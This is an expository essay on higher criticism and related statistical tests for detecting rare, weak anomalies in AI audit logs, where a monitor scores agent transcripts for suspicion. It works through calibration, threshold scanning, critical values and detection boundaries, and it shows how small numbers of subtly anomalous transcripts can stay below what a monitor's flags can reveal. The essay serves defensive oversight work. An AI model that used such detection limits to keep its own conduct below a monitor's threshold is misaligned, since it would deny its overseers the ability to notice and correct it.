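# Higher Criticism for Sparse Anomalies in AI Audit Logs

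## What would it mean to combine weak evidence from many transcripts?

Higher criticism is a statistical test for large collections of results in which no single result is convincing. The statistician counts the results that look mildly unusual and compares that count with the number expected by chance. A large enough surplus suggests that something in the collection is wrong. John Tukey described the idea in class notes at Princeton in 1976. Donoho and Jin gave it its modern form in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2004), and researchers have since used it on gene data, disease counts and maps of the cosmic microwave background. The records that AI companies keep of their models' behaviour pose a similar problem, because nearly all of the many items are harmless but a few may not be.

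Each of those records is a transcript of one conversation or one agent run, including any tool calls. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes how companies check the transcripts of agents that work inside the company. A monitor, which is a classifier or language model, reads each transcript afterwards and scores how suspicious it is. Transcripts that score above a set threshold are flagged for human reviewers, who read them, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide what to do. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors. An audit log consists of the transcripts and their scores, kept for later review.

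Suppose a monitor flags 130 transcripts in a log of 10,000. A reviewer opens them one by one and closes them all because each has an ordinary explanation. In one, for example, an agent read a configuration file it did not strictly need, and in another, it retried a command after a permissions error. But if innocent work normally produces about 100 flags per 10,000 transcripts, this log has about 30 more than expected, and the reviewer's individual verdicts, though reasonable, do not explain the excess.

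Ronald Fisher described sets of tests of which "few or none can be claimed individually as significant" although the results as a whole look too extreme for chance, in a passage reprinted in Cousins (2007), *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values*. A similar problem arises in monitoring AI systems. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and one click isn't enough to tell which. They object that ordinary classifiers reduce each interaction to a single number, which makes such patterns hard to see. The same objection applies to higher criticism, which uses those numbers and can detect a problem only if the anomalous transcripts score at least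 a little higher, on average, than ordinary ones.

### From scores to p-values

If a monitor gives a transcript a score of 0.62, whether that is high depends on how the monitor scores ordinary work. The p-value is the probability that an innocent transcript would score at least as high. Converting scores to p-values is called calibration, and it requires a calibration set of reference transcripts that the audit team believes to be innocent. If the set holds 999 transcripts and 29 of them score 0.62 or more, counting the new transcript with them gives an estimated p-value of (29 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.03. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, describe nearly the same method in disease surveillance, where Neill and Lingwall ranked a region's current case count against its past counts.

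If only one transcript in a thousand is anomalous, most transcripts with a p-value near 0.03 are innocent. Cousins warns against misreading a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the transcript is innocent.

The p-values of innocent transcripts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which statisticians call a uniform distribution. By definition, a transcript gets a p-value of 0.03 or less when its score falls in the top 3% of innocent scores, so 3% of innocent transcripts get a p-value that low. The same holds at every cut-off, so a tenth of innocent transcripts have p-values below 0.1 and half have p-values below 0.5. The distribution is exactly uniform only when scores vary continuously. A monitor that grades from 1 to 10 produces p-values in coarse steps, and *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) notes that real data are often discrete in this way. If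 the monitor is any good, the p-values of anomalous transcripts bunch towards zero, and statisticians look for that bunching.

The test is of the global null hypothesis that no transcript in the collection is anomalous. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, use a hypothesis of the same form to audit machine-learning systems. In their example, a hospital model reads X-rays, CT scans and other kinds of image, and the global null is that it works as intended on every kind. Rejecting the null means that the model fails on at least one kind. They distinguish sparse failures, which affect one or a few kinds, from dense failures, which affect many. A rare problem in an audit log is a sparse failure in this sense.

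A test of the global null can make two kinds of error. It can raise an alarm over a clean log, and the probability of that is its false alarm rate. A team that tests a fresh log every week at a false alarm rate of 5% should expect two or three false alarms a year even if every log is clean. The test can also fail to raise an alarm over a log that contains anomalies. Power is the probability of an alarm when anomalous transcripts are present. It depends on how subtle the anomalies are, because thirty blatant transcripts are much easier to detect than thirty subtle ones. Bharti and colleagues, whose data arrive in a continuous stream, judge power by how soon the alarm comes, but for a finished log the probability of an alarm is enough.

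Two transcripts are independent if the p-value of one carries no information about the p-value of the other. Cousins pictures this as a plot of one p-value against the other for many innocent pairs, in which the points fill a square evenly. Runs by two users on unrelated tasks should produce this pattern. If the runs share a prompt template, the points may instead crowd towards the diagonal, because wording that raises the monitor's score in one run will tend to raise it in the other.

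### Tukey's 250 tests

Tukey introduced higher criticism with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 of them significant at the 5% level, meaning that 11 have p-values of 0.05 or less. The psychologist is proud of this until a senior researcher (Donoho and Jin wonder whether it was Tukey) points out that about 12.5 significant results, 5% of 250, would be expected by chance alone.

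Tukey's proposal was to run a significance test on the number of significant tests, with a second-level score:

score = √N × (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

Here N is the number of tests. The bracket holds the surplus, and the other terms rescale it by how much the share varies through luck, so that the score reads in standard deviations. For the psychologist the share is 11/250 = 0.044, a shortfall of 0.006. Multiplying by √250, about 15.81, and dividing by 0.218 gives roughly −0.435, which Donoho and Jin print as −0.43. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would make the whole body of tests significant. The psychologist would have needed 20 significant results to get there. (Brožek and Tiede had used the same statistic in psychometrics even earlier, without the name, which at the time also belonged to a school of biblical scholarship.)

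The same calculation applies to the audit log, with 0.01 in place of 0.05 because the threshold flags 1% of innocent transcripts. The observed share is 130/10,000 = 0.013, so the score is 100 × 0.003/0.0995, or about 3.0. Only about two clean logs in a thousand would show a surplus that large. But innocent transcripts alone would produce around 100 of the 130 flags, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in most of them is right, and the other 30 or so may look much the same.

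Counting is only one way to pool p-values. Fisher's method multiplies them. Two transcripts with p-values of 0.06 and 0.07 both miss a 5% cut-off, but Fisher's method gives them a combined p-value of 0.027. Tippett's method, from 1931, uses only the smallest p-value. Cousins lists eight methods and takes the length of the list as a sign that the question is badly posed, because the best method depends on how any anomalies would show up.

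The log of 10,000 makes this concrete. Let thirty transcripts be anomalous, each with a p-value of 0.01.

- Tippett's method misses them. For a 5% false alarm rate it needs a p-value of about 0.000005 somewhere in the log, and these are nowhere near that.
- Fisher's method very probably misses them too. It amounts to adding up −2 ln p over all the transcripts, a sum that averages 20,000 on a clean log with a standard deviation of 200. The thirty anomalous transcripts raise it by about 216, hardly more than one standard deviation.
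- The count at the 1% threshold puts the surplus at three standard deviations.

The example makes counting look more effective than it would be in a real audit, because the threshold sits exactly where the anomalies are. An audit team would not know where that is. Donoho and Jin address this by computing Tukey's score over a range of thresholds and keeping the largest value. Statisticians now call this maximum higher criticism.

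### Whether, how many, which

We can conclude little even from a score of 3.0. In *Properties of Higher Criticism Under Strong Dependence*, Hall and Jin (2008) rank three tasks from easiest to hardest: deciding whether a collection contains any anomalies, estimating what share of it is anomalous, and identifying the anomalous items. Anyone with a correct list of the anomalous transcripts can count them, and anyone with a correct count knows whether it is zero, but completing an easier task doesn't guarantee that we can complete a harder one.

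In the log with 130 flags, the evidence that some transcripts are anomalous is fairly good, but how many is much less certain. The log has thirty more flags than expected by chance, but chance alone moves the count by about ten in either direction, so a true surplus of fifteen or forty-five would not be very surprising. The count also leaves out anomalous transcripts that scored below the threshold. The flags don't settle which transcripts are anomalous, because each flagged transcript still has roughly a three-in-four chance of being innocent.

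The best-known method for the hardest task, identifying the individual anomalies, is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It returns a list of suspects and keeps the expected share of false ones below a chosen limit, such as 5%. To decide whether all 130 flagged transcripts can go on the list, it estimates that share by dividing the cut-off, 0.01, by the share of transcripts that passed it, 0.013. The result is 0.77, far above 0.05, so it would not return that list. Donoho and Jin describe this as typical when anomalies are both rare and weak: the procedure limits false discoveries but makes very few discoveries. For such cases they recommend testing only whether any signal exists, and they say that higher criticism is built for this. Cai, Jin and Low, motivated by a study of objects in the Kuiper Belt, later developed it into an estimator of the anomalous share, but the test itself shows only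 whether anomalies are present. In Donoho and Jin's model, a test can reliably detect some anomalies as a group even though no method can reliably estimate them one by one.

### Two assumptions

The score of 3.0 depends on two assumptions about the p-values.

The first is that each p-value is valid. An innocent transcript must have no more than a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less, and likewise at every other level. Suppose the team built its calibration set in spring, and by autumn the agents have moved on to longer coding tasks, which the monitor scores as slightly more suspicious. If 1.3% of innocent transcripts now pass the threshold instead of 1%, a log of 10,000 will contain about 130 flags even if it has no anomalies. The drift is hard to notice in any one transcript, but it accounts for the whole surplus of 30 flags.

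The second assumption is that the p-values are independent. The denominator in Tukey's formula measures how much the count varies when each transcript's result is independent of the others. Hall and Jin found that weak, short-range dependence makes little difference to higher criticism, while strong dependence changes its behaviour dramatically. An audit log could easily contain strong dependence. For example, if thirty innocent runs share a prompt template, and a phrase in that template happens to push the monitor's score over the threshold, the formula treats the thirty extra flags as independent even though they have the same cause.

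## How does higher criticism scan the thresholds?

We assume for now that the p-values are valid and independent. The audit team still does not know which threshold would best reveal any anomalies. Higher criticism scans a range of thresholds, so the team does not have to choose one.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Take two invented logs of 10,000 transcripts each. One contains 400 anomalous transcripts whose suspicion scores are only slightly raised, by one standard deviation on average. The other contains just five, raised by 4.5 standard deviations. If suspicion scores follow the normal curve, Tukey's score averages the following at four thresholds:

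| Threshold | 400 weak anomalies | 5 strong anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

A team that always counted at 5% would usually notice the 400 weak anomalies but almost never the five strong ones, and the reverse would be true at 0.0001.

The five strong transcripts can't be detected at the 5% threshold because about 500 innocent transcripts also pass it, and chance moves that number by about 22 in either direction. A formula in Qiu's *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) implies that this is a general limit in very large collections. Roughly, if there are fewer anomalous transcripts than the square root of the number of innocent ones expected to pass a fixed threshold, counting the transcripts that pass will not reveal the anomalies, no matter how suspicious they look. Qiu also shows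 that scanning all thresholds from 1/N to 1/2 can detect whatever the best single threshold could have detected, without the team having to know which one that was.

Donoho and Jin found that for weak anomalies in very large collections, the best threshold is about twice as far out as the typical anomalous score. Few anomalous transcripts score that high, but innocent ones become rare even faster as scores rise, so the anomalous ones make up a larger share of the transcripts above the threshold. A team that knew how far the anomalous scores were shifted might still count in the wrong place by setting the threshold at the typical anomalous score, where anomalous transcripts are most common.

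### The statistic

Written as a maximum over thresholds α, the statistic is

HC = max over α ≤ α₀ of √N × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The number α₀ is the upper limit of the scan. There are infinitely many thresholds below it, but at most N of them need checking. As the threshold rises from one p-value towards the next, the observed count stays the same while the expected count grows, so the score falls. It jumps up again only when the threshold reaches another p-value. The maximum must therefore lie at one of the p-values themselves. If p(i) stands for the i-th smallest, the share of p-values at or below it is i/N, and the statistic becomes

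HC = max over i ≤ α₀N of √N × (i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i)))

To compute it, the audit team would

1. turn every suspicion score into a p-value,
2. sort the p-values from smallest to largest,
3. work out the score in the formula for each rank i, up to α₀N,
4. keep the largest score and compare it with a critical value, which is the level that a clean log exceeds only at the chosen false alarm rate.

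Sorting takes most of the computing time, which grows as N log N. A log of 100,000 transcripts therefore takes about 12.5 times as much computing time as a log of 10,000, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

Donoho and Jin often set α₀ to 1/2. *Higher criticism for rare and weak non-proportional hazard deviations in survival analysis* (2023) typically uses 0.3, and Stepanova and Pavlenko (2014), in *Goodness-of-fit tests based on sup-functionals of weighted empirical processes*, describe it as "a number like 0.1 or 0.2". They also prove that the statistic's limiting distribution on clean data is the same for every α₀. The lower end of the scan matters more. According to Qiu, leaving out the large thresholds slightly reduces power against fairly common anomalies, while a scan that stops well above 1/N can miss the rarest anomalies however strong they are.

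### A log of 10,000 transcripts

Here is another invented log. None of its p-values passes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false alarm rate by the number of tests and so demands a p-value of 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005 or less. A search for one damning transcript would come back empty. The counts at four thresholds are these:

| Threshold | Expected count | Observed count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
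| 0.05 | 500 | 520 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 125 | 2.51 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 24 | 4.43 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |

The surplus of 20 at the 5% threshold is within the ordinary variation of a count of 500. At 0.001 the surplus is smaller, only 14, but chance moves a count of 10 by only about three, so the score is much higher. (To obtain p-values as small as 0.0001, the team would need a calibration set of at least 9,999 transcripts.)

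A full scan computes the score at every sorted p-value up to rank 5,000, rather than at only four thresholds, and takes the highest. In this log the result must be at least 4.43, the score at 0.001, because the 24th smallest p-value is at or below 0.001 and its score is at least as high. If that p-value were 0.00095, its score would be 4.71.

If the team had chosen the 0.001 threshold in advance and checked no others, 24 flags would be strong evidence, since only about one clean log in 8,300 produces that many. But the team looked at thousands of scores and kept the largest, which tends to be high even on a clean log, so the critical value has to allow for that selection.

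### What the scan costs

The allowance is small because scores at nearby thresholds count many of the same transcripts. The transcripts that pass a threshold of 0.009 make up most of those that pass 0.01, and on a clean log the two scores have a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation between the scores at 0.001 and 0.01 is only about 0.32. The correlation depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two thresholds, so it is useful to measure the length of a scan in tenfold steps. A scan from 1/N to 1/2 covers fewer than four such steps in a log of 10,000 transcripts and fewer than six in a log of a million.

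The number of nearly independent scores therefore grows like log N. The largest of K independent standardised scores grows like √(2 log K), so replacing K with log N gives √(2 log log N). Donoho and Jin proved that the ratio of HC to this quantity approaches 1 on clean data as N increases. The value of √(2 log log N) is 2.29 for a million p-values and 2.50 for ten billion. If the scores at all N thresholds were independent, the largest would be around √(2 log N), which is 5.3 for a million and 6.8 for ten billion.

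*On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) studies a close relative of higher criticism that scans the same sorted p-values but scores each one by its exact probability on clean data. For large N, scanning the whole collection requires about the same correction for multiple testing as running 2 log N × log log N independent tests. For 10,000 transcripts, that is about 41 tests, far fewer than the 10,000 p-values in the scan.

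### The smallest p-value

For the original statistic these theoretical figures are much too optimistic, and the trouble comes mostly from the smallest p-value. On a clean log it averages about 1/N. Write it as E/N, where E is a random quantity that averages 1 and follows an exponential distribution. With i = 1, the formula for HC then gives a score close to

1/√E − √E

The score exceeds a large value t only when E falls below about 1/t², which happens with probability of about 1/t². The smallest p-value alone therefore pushes the score above 10 in about one clean log in a hundred, and above 31 in about one in a thousand. An ordinary standardised score would practically never reach 10. In a log of 10,000, a single p-value of one in a million gives a score of 9.9.

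A team that wants a 1% false alarm rate must therefore set the critical value at about 10, so a surplus anywhere else in the log must also reach 10 to trigger an alarm. In an example from Moscovich and colleagues, half of 100 p-values lie at or below 0.25, where a quarter would be expected by chance. That surplus is about 5.8 standard deviations, yet it does not trigger an alarm at the 1% level.

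*Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner, 2016) compares how higher criticism and related tests distribute their false alarms across ranked p-values. For each rank, it calculates the probability that the p-value at that rank would by itself cause an alarm on clean data. For higher criticism with 1,000 p-values, these probabilities were high at the extreme ranks and low in the middle, and they varied more than for any related test in the comparison.

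### HC+

Donoho and Jin's remedy, called HC+, takes the maximum only over p-values larger than 1/N:

HC+ = max over i ≤ α₀N with p(i) > 1/N of √N × (i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i)))

The p-values below 1/N keep their ranks, so they still add to the count at every higher threshold, but their own scores can't be the maximum. If the smallest p-value is above 1/N, its score is negative. A p-value of rank i that barely exceeds 1/N scores about i − 1. A clean log would therefore need eleven p-values near or below 1/N to reach 10 at the low end of the scan, and on average it has only one by chance.

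Donoho and Jin found the critical values of both versions by simulation. They drew N uniform random numbers to stand in for the p-values of a clean log, computed the statistic, and repeated this 100,000 times. Only 1% of the simulated logs exceeded the critical value at the 1% level. The table below gives their rounded results for logs of 5,000 to 25,000 transcripts. Its last column comes from a theoretical formula for very large N.

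| False alarm rate | HC+ | Original HC | Limiting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 0.5% | 4.3 | 14 | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 31 | 5.0 |

The score of 4.43 in the invented log passes the HC+ critical value at the 0.5% level but not at the 0.1% level. If it is the highest score in a full scan, a clean log would score at least that high less than once in 200 scans but more than once in 1,000. This assumes the transcripts are independent. If they came in clusters, the same counts would be much weaker evidence. With the original statistic, a maximum of 4.43 would not pass the critical value even at the 5% level.

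HC+ is better than the original statistic at detecting some kinds of anomaly and worse at detecting others. *Higher criticism* (Li and Siegmund, 2014) compares their power in simulations at the 1% level, measured as how often each raised an alarm when anomalous results were mixed into otherwise clean collections. With 30,000 p-values, about 150 of them anomalous and shifted by two standard deviations, HC+ had a power of 68% and the original statistic 17%. With 5,000 p-values, about five of them anomalous and shifted by four standard deviations, HC+ had a power of 32% and the original 71%.

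In that second kind of case, most of the original statistic's power comes from the smallest p-value. A team that prefers HC+ could recover some of that power by also running a Bonferroni check, provided it split its false alarm rate between the two tests.

Another way to limit the influence of the smallest p-value is to replace p(i) with i/N under the square root, which keeps the first score from exceeding 1. Donoho and Jin use this variant to choose which measurements to feed into a classifier. It did poorly as a detector in simulations by Moscovich and colleagues, where at least one of the other tests had more power for every combination of rarity and strength they tried.

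### Why simulate?

The formula behind the last column would be convenient if it were accurate. With L = log log N and a false alarm rate of a, it gives a critical value of

[2L + ½ log L − ½ log(4π) − log log(1/(1 − a))] / √(2L)

For 10,000 transcripts and a 1% false alarm rate, this comes to 3.88, which is close to the simulated value for HC+. But a team that used 3.88 with the original statistic would get false alarms on at least 5.7% of clean logs because of the smallest p-value alone.

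Li and Siegmund trace the error to a step in the derivation that treats the counts as normally distributed. Counts of rare events follow the Poisson distribution, which has a longer upper tail. In the invented log, 24 flags where chance predicts 10 would be a one-in-8,300 event under the Poisson distribution, but one in 210,000 under the normal. The approximation improves extremely slowly as collections grow. Moscovich and colleagues calculate that keeping one of its error terms below 10%, at the rank equal to the fourth root of N (the tenth smallest p-value in a log of 10,000), could take more than 1.7 × 10¹⁵ samples. *Signal detection via Phi-divergences for general mixtures* (2018) advises against critical values from the limiting distribution unless the sample is "really huge", and recommends simulation or an exact calculation.

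Exact calculation is practical for logs of moderate size. The algorithm of Moscovich and colleagues takes about a second for 4,000 p-values. Its running time grows with the square of N, and it can handle up to about 50,000 p-values. *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (2020) also covers higher criticism.

Simulation with uniform random numbers and exact calculation both assume that p-values are uniform on clean data. When the p-values come in coarse steps, critical values obtained this way can be too high, as *Higher criticism for rare and weak non-proportional hazard deviations in survival analysis* found for survival data, so the test raises fewer alarms than it should. These methods can also make a result look more significant than it is. Donoho and Jin computed a higher criticism score of 6.1 for 3,571 genes in a leukaemia study. Simulation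 from the assumed distribution gave a p-value of about 0.00005 for that score. When they shuffled the actual measurements to remove any real differences between patients, and recomputed the score 1,000 times, the p-value was about 0.01, which was still significant but some 200 times larger. The gene scores probably did not quite follow the normal curve that the simulation assumed.

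## How rare and how weak can a signal be and still be detected?

A critical value limits false alarms, but it does not show which problems the test would miss. Statisticians study this with a model in which a small share of the scores is slightly too high. For very large collections, they know which combinations of rarity and weakness at least one test can detect and which no test can. We still assume that the p-values are valid and the transcripts are independent.

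### The rare/weak model

Innocent transcripts have suspicion scores that follow the standard normal curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anomalous transcripts follow the same curve moved up by μ, the signal strength. Each transcript has a probability ε of being anomalous. If ε and μ stayed fixed while the log grew, almost any sensible test would succeed in the end, and the theory could not tell good tests from bad ones. The model therefore makes anomalies rarer as N grows, and lets their strength rise only slowly to compensate:

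ε = N^(−β) and μ = √(2 r log N)

The logarithm is the natural one. Anomalies become rarer as β increases and stronger as r increases. In a log of a million transcripts, β = 1/2 corresponds to 1,000 anomalous transcripts, β = 2/3 to 100 and β = 5/6 to 10.

The difficult cases have β between 1/2 and 1 and r between 0 and 1. When β is above 1/2, anomalous transcripts are too rare to noticeably raise the log's average score. When r is below 1, μ is less than √(2 log N), which is roughly the highest score that N innocent transcripts produce (5.26 for a million). A typical anomalous transcript then scores lower than the highest-scoring innocent one.

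### The detection boundary

Ingster showed in the late 1990s that a sharp line divides these cases, and Jin later found it independently. Anomalies are detectable if r is greater than

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4,
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

Above this curve, there is a test whose false alarm rate and probability of missing the anomalies both shrink to zero as N grows. Below it, the two error probabilities add up to nearly 1 for every test, so no test does much better than random guessing.

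Ingster's result concerns the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the observed scores would be with and without anomalies. No test can do better when β and r are known, but an audit team knows neither, and Donoho and Jin note that wrong values can make the test fail. Choosing the values that best fit the data also fails, because the resulting ratio tends to infinity even on clean data. Ingster also devised a procedure that works in principle by trying a growing list of candidate values, but Donoho and Jin describe it as complex and closely tied to this one model.

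Donoho and Jin proved that the power of higher criticism approaches 1 everywhere above the boundary, even though the method does not use β or r. This works because scanning across thresholds raises the score of a clean log only to about √(2 log log N). Above the boundary, the score at the best threshold grows like a positive power of N, which eventually exceeds that level. The proof does not cover points exactly on the boundary, where higher criticism has no power in the limit, according to *Detectability of nonparametric signals* (2017).

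### Where the evidence lies

Both parts of the boundary come from a short calculation. Put the threshold at √(2 q log N), so that q describes the threshold in the same way that r describes the signal. If we ignore factors that change only as fast as powers of log N, then for thresholds above μ

- about N^(1−q) innocent transcripts pass,
- chance moves that number by about N^((1−q)/2),
- about N^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) anomalous transcripts pass.

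Tukey's score is the surplus divided by the chance variation, so it behaves like N raised to the power

(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

Raising the threshold has two opposing effects on this exponent. It removes innocent transcripts, which reduces chance variation and increases the q/2 term, but it also removes anomalous transcripts, which increases the squared term. When the threshold is at the typical anomalous score (q = r), the squared term is zero and grows slowly at first, so raising the threshold further helps. The two effects balance at √q = 2√r, which is a threshold of 2μ. The exponent is then r − (β − 1/2), which is positive exactly when r exceeds β − 1/2, the first part of the boundary.

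If β = 0.55 and r = 0.09, a log of a million transcripts contains about 500 anomalous ones, shifted by 1.58 standard deviations.

| Threshold | Innocent transcripts above it | Chance variation | Anomalous transcripts above it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | N^0.91 | N^0.455 | N^0.45 | N^−0.005 |
| 2μ | N^0.64 | N^0.32 | N^0.36 | N^0.04 |
| √(2 log N) | N^0 | N^0 | N^−0.04 | N^−0.04 |

Of the three scores, only the one at 2μ grows. At μ, more anomalous transcripts exceed the threshold, but slightly too few to stand out from the variation in the number of innocent ones. At √(2 log N), almost no transcripts of either kind remain. By Donoho and Jin's formula, the score in this example grows at any threshold between about 1.06μ and 2.94μ.

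When r reaches 1/4, 2μ equals √(2 log N). Hardly any innocent transcripts score above that level, so raising the threshold further would only exclude anomalous ones. The best threshold therefore stays at √(2 log N) for larger r, and the exponent becomes (1 − β) − (1 − √r)². Setting this exponent to zero gives the second part of the boundary.

### A log of a million transcripts

The boundary is easier to read in terms of K, the number of anomalous transcripts. For K above the fourth root of N, which is about 32 in a log of a million, it lies at

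μ = √(2 log(√N / K))

With 100 anomalous transcripts, √N/K is 10, so the boundary is √(2 × 2.303), or 2.15 standard deviations. In the original formula, β = 2/3 gives r = 1/6 and μ = √(2 × 13.816/6), which is also 2.15.

For smaller K the boundary is

μ = √(2 log N) − √(2 log K)

With ten anomalous transcripts, this is 5.26 − 2.15 = 3.11. The first term approximates the highest innocent score, and the second approximates how far the highest of the K anomalous scores rises above their average. The boundary is therefore the average anomalous score at which the highest anomalous and innocent scores are about equal.

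The table gives the boundary in standard deviations for several values of K, alongside the strength needed by a test that uses only the highest score.

| Anomalous transcripts in a million | Detection boundary | Needed by the highest-score test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 300 | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| 30 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 3.11 | 3.11 |

We can also fix the strength of the anomalies and ask how rare they can be. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) presents the boundary this way. On the first part of the curve, the smallest detectable number of anomalies is √N × e^(−μ²/2). For anomalies shifted by two standard deviations (μ = 2), that is about 135 in a log of a million transcripts and 14 in a log of 10,000, so a log a hundred times larger needs only ten times as many. Pooling logs therefore helps if the problem occurs at a steady rate,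 but if all the anomalies fall in one week, adding months of clean transcripts makes them harder to detect.

These figures are asymptotic, and they are too optimistic for a real log of a million transcripts. If 100 anomalous transcripts were shifted by 2.15 standard deviations, about nine innocent transcripts and 1.6 anomalous ones would exceed a threshold of 2μ. That surplus is half a standard deviation of the innocent count, and no other threshold does much better. HC+ must reach about 4 to raise an alarm at the 1% level, and the anomalies would have to be shifted by about 3.0 standard deviations for the expected surplus to reach that score. At that strength, about four anomalous transcripts would have p-values below one in a million, compared with one innocent transcript expected by chance.

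Ten anomalies shifted by 3.11 standard deviations are no easier to detect. A Bonferroni test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm when a score reaches 5.33, and at least one of the ten would reach that in only about one log in eight. The shift would have to be about 3.8 standard deviations for an even chance of an alarm.

### How other tests compare

Donoho and Jin proved that a test that uses only the highest score, such as Tippett's method or the Bonferroni correction, works only if r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range of β. It therefore matches higher criticism when β is at least 3/4, but is weaker when anomalies are more common, because it doesn't use a surplus of moderately high scores. The difference is greatest at β = 1/2, where it requires r above 0.086 and higher criticism can detect anomalies with any r above zero. In the table above, the difference is only 0.07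 standard deviations for 100 anomalous transcripts, but it becomes substantial when there are several hundred.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can also serve as a test of the global null, with an alarm whenever it flags at least one transcript. Donoho and Jin proved that this test has the same detection boundary as the highest score, even though it examines every rank. This is because it depends on the proportion of transcripts above the threshold that are anomalous, while higher criticism compares the number of anomalous transcripts there with chance variation. In the example with β = 0.55, about N^0.36 anomalous transcripts pass the 2μ threshold, along with N^0.64 ordinary ones. The anomalous proportion shrinks towards zero as the log grows, so Benjamini–Hochberg finds nothing. The chance variation in the count is only about N^0.32, however, so higher criticism can still detect the surplus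 in a large enough log.

Fisher's method fails for every β above 1/2 if r is at most 1. In a log of a million transcripts with no anomalies, its sum has a standard deviation of about 2,000. If 100 transcripts each had a p-value of one in a million, they would raise the sum by about 2,560, or 1.3 standard deviations, even though only one p-value that small would be expected by chance. When β is below 1/2, anomalies number more than √N and summing becomes effective. For example, shifting 10,000 of a million transcripts by half a standard deviation raises the average score by five times the standard deviation of that average. *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures* (Cai, Jeng and Jin, 2011) showed that higher criticism is optimal on both sides of β = 1/2, so a team need not know in advance whether the anomalies are sparse.

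The Berk–Jones test, which scores each sorted p-value by its probability on clean data, reaches the same boundary as higher criticism. Where the surplus is small compared with the expected count, the likelihood version of its score is about half the square of the higher criticism score, so both tests measure the same evidence. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) describes a family of statistics that reach the boundary, including both tests. *Unification of Rare and Weak Detection Models using Moderate Deviations Analysis* (2021) proves that both are optimal in a wider class of rare/weak models.

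Theory does not settle the choice between the two tests, so it depends on their power in logs of realistic size. Li and Siegmund found that Berk–Jones had more power over a broad range of sample sizes. They attribute this to the strong influence of the smallest p-values on higher criticism, which reduces its power unless there are very few anomalies. In several simulations by Moscovich and colleagues, the exact version of Berk–Jones also compared well with related tests. Donoho and Jin prefer higher criticism because its statistic grows faster in part of the detectable region, but an audit team would care more about power at a fixed false alarm rate, where the evidence favours Berk–Jones.

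### How large does the log have to be?

Donoho and Jin tested their theory on a million simulated scores drawn from the standard normal curve. They computed both versions of higher criticism, replaced 1,000 of the scores with draws from a curve shifted by 2.04 standard deviations (β = 1/2 and r = 0.15), and computed both versions again. They repeated the experiment 100 times. In their later review, they report nearly the same simulation, with a shift of 2, and describe the scores with and without anomalies as "well separated".

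We can work out what the scan would find on average in the original simulation:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Innocent transcripts above it | Anomalous transcripts above it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 (μ) | 20,900 | 500 | 3.4 |
| 3.40 | 337 | 86 | 4.7 |
| 4.07 (2μ) | 23 | 21 | 4.3 |

The score is higher at 2μ than at μ, as the theory predicts, but it is higher still at about 1.7μ. Even with a million transcripts, the factors that the exponents ignore are large enough to move the best threshold. This shift is harmless because Higher Criticism scans a range of thresholds and doesn't need to know the best one in advance.

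A Bonferroni test at the 5% level would raise an alarm in only about 42% of these logs, because an average of only 0.5 anomalous transcripts per log would reach its threshold of 5.33. Fisher's method would do well, because the 1,000 anomalous transcripts would raise its sum by about 3.3 standard deviations. But the simulation has β = 1/2, which is the edge of the range in which Fisher's method fails. With 100 anomalies of the same strength, the sum would rise by only a third of a standard deviation.

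The simulated anomalies were fairly strong for their number. Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample sizes "can become enormous" closer to the boundary, and they illustrate this with the expected score at 2μ for two weaker signals. Both signals have β = 1/2, where in theory any r above zero is detectable.

| N | Expected score, r = 0.1 | Expected score, r = 0.05 | √(2 log log N) |
|---|---|---|---|
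| 10^6 | 2.76 | 1.64 | 2.29 |
| 10^8 | 4.07 | 1.93 | 2.41 |
| 10^10 | 6.10 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The last column is the reference level that the statistic approaches on clean data. With r = 0.05, the signal lies inside the detectable region, but the expected score is still below the reference level at ten billion transcripts. By the same formula, the score reaches 4, roughly the HC+ critical value at the 1% level, only at around 10^16 transcripts, which is more than any audit log contains. Donoho and Jin left open whether the theory describes practice in small samples and whether their proposed applications, such as the early detection of a bioweapon attack, were realistic.

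Their 2015 review cites more encouraging numerical studies, in which the transition from almost no power to good power was fairly narrow for reasonably large N and narrowed further as N grew. But a narrow transition can still occur at a greater signal strength than the formula predicts, as it does in the million-entry log above.

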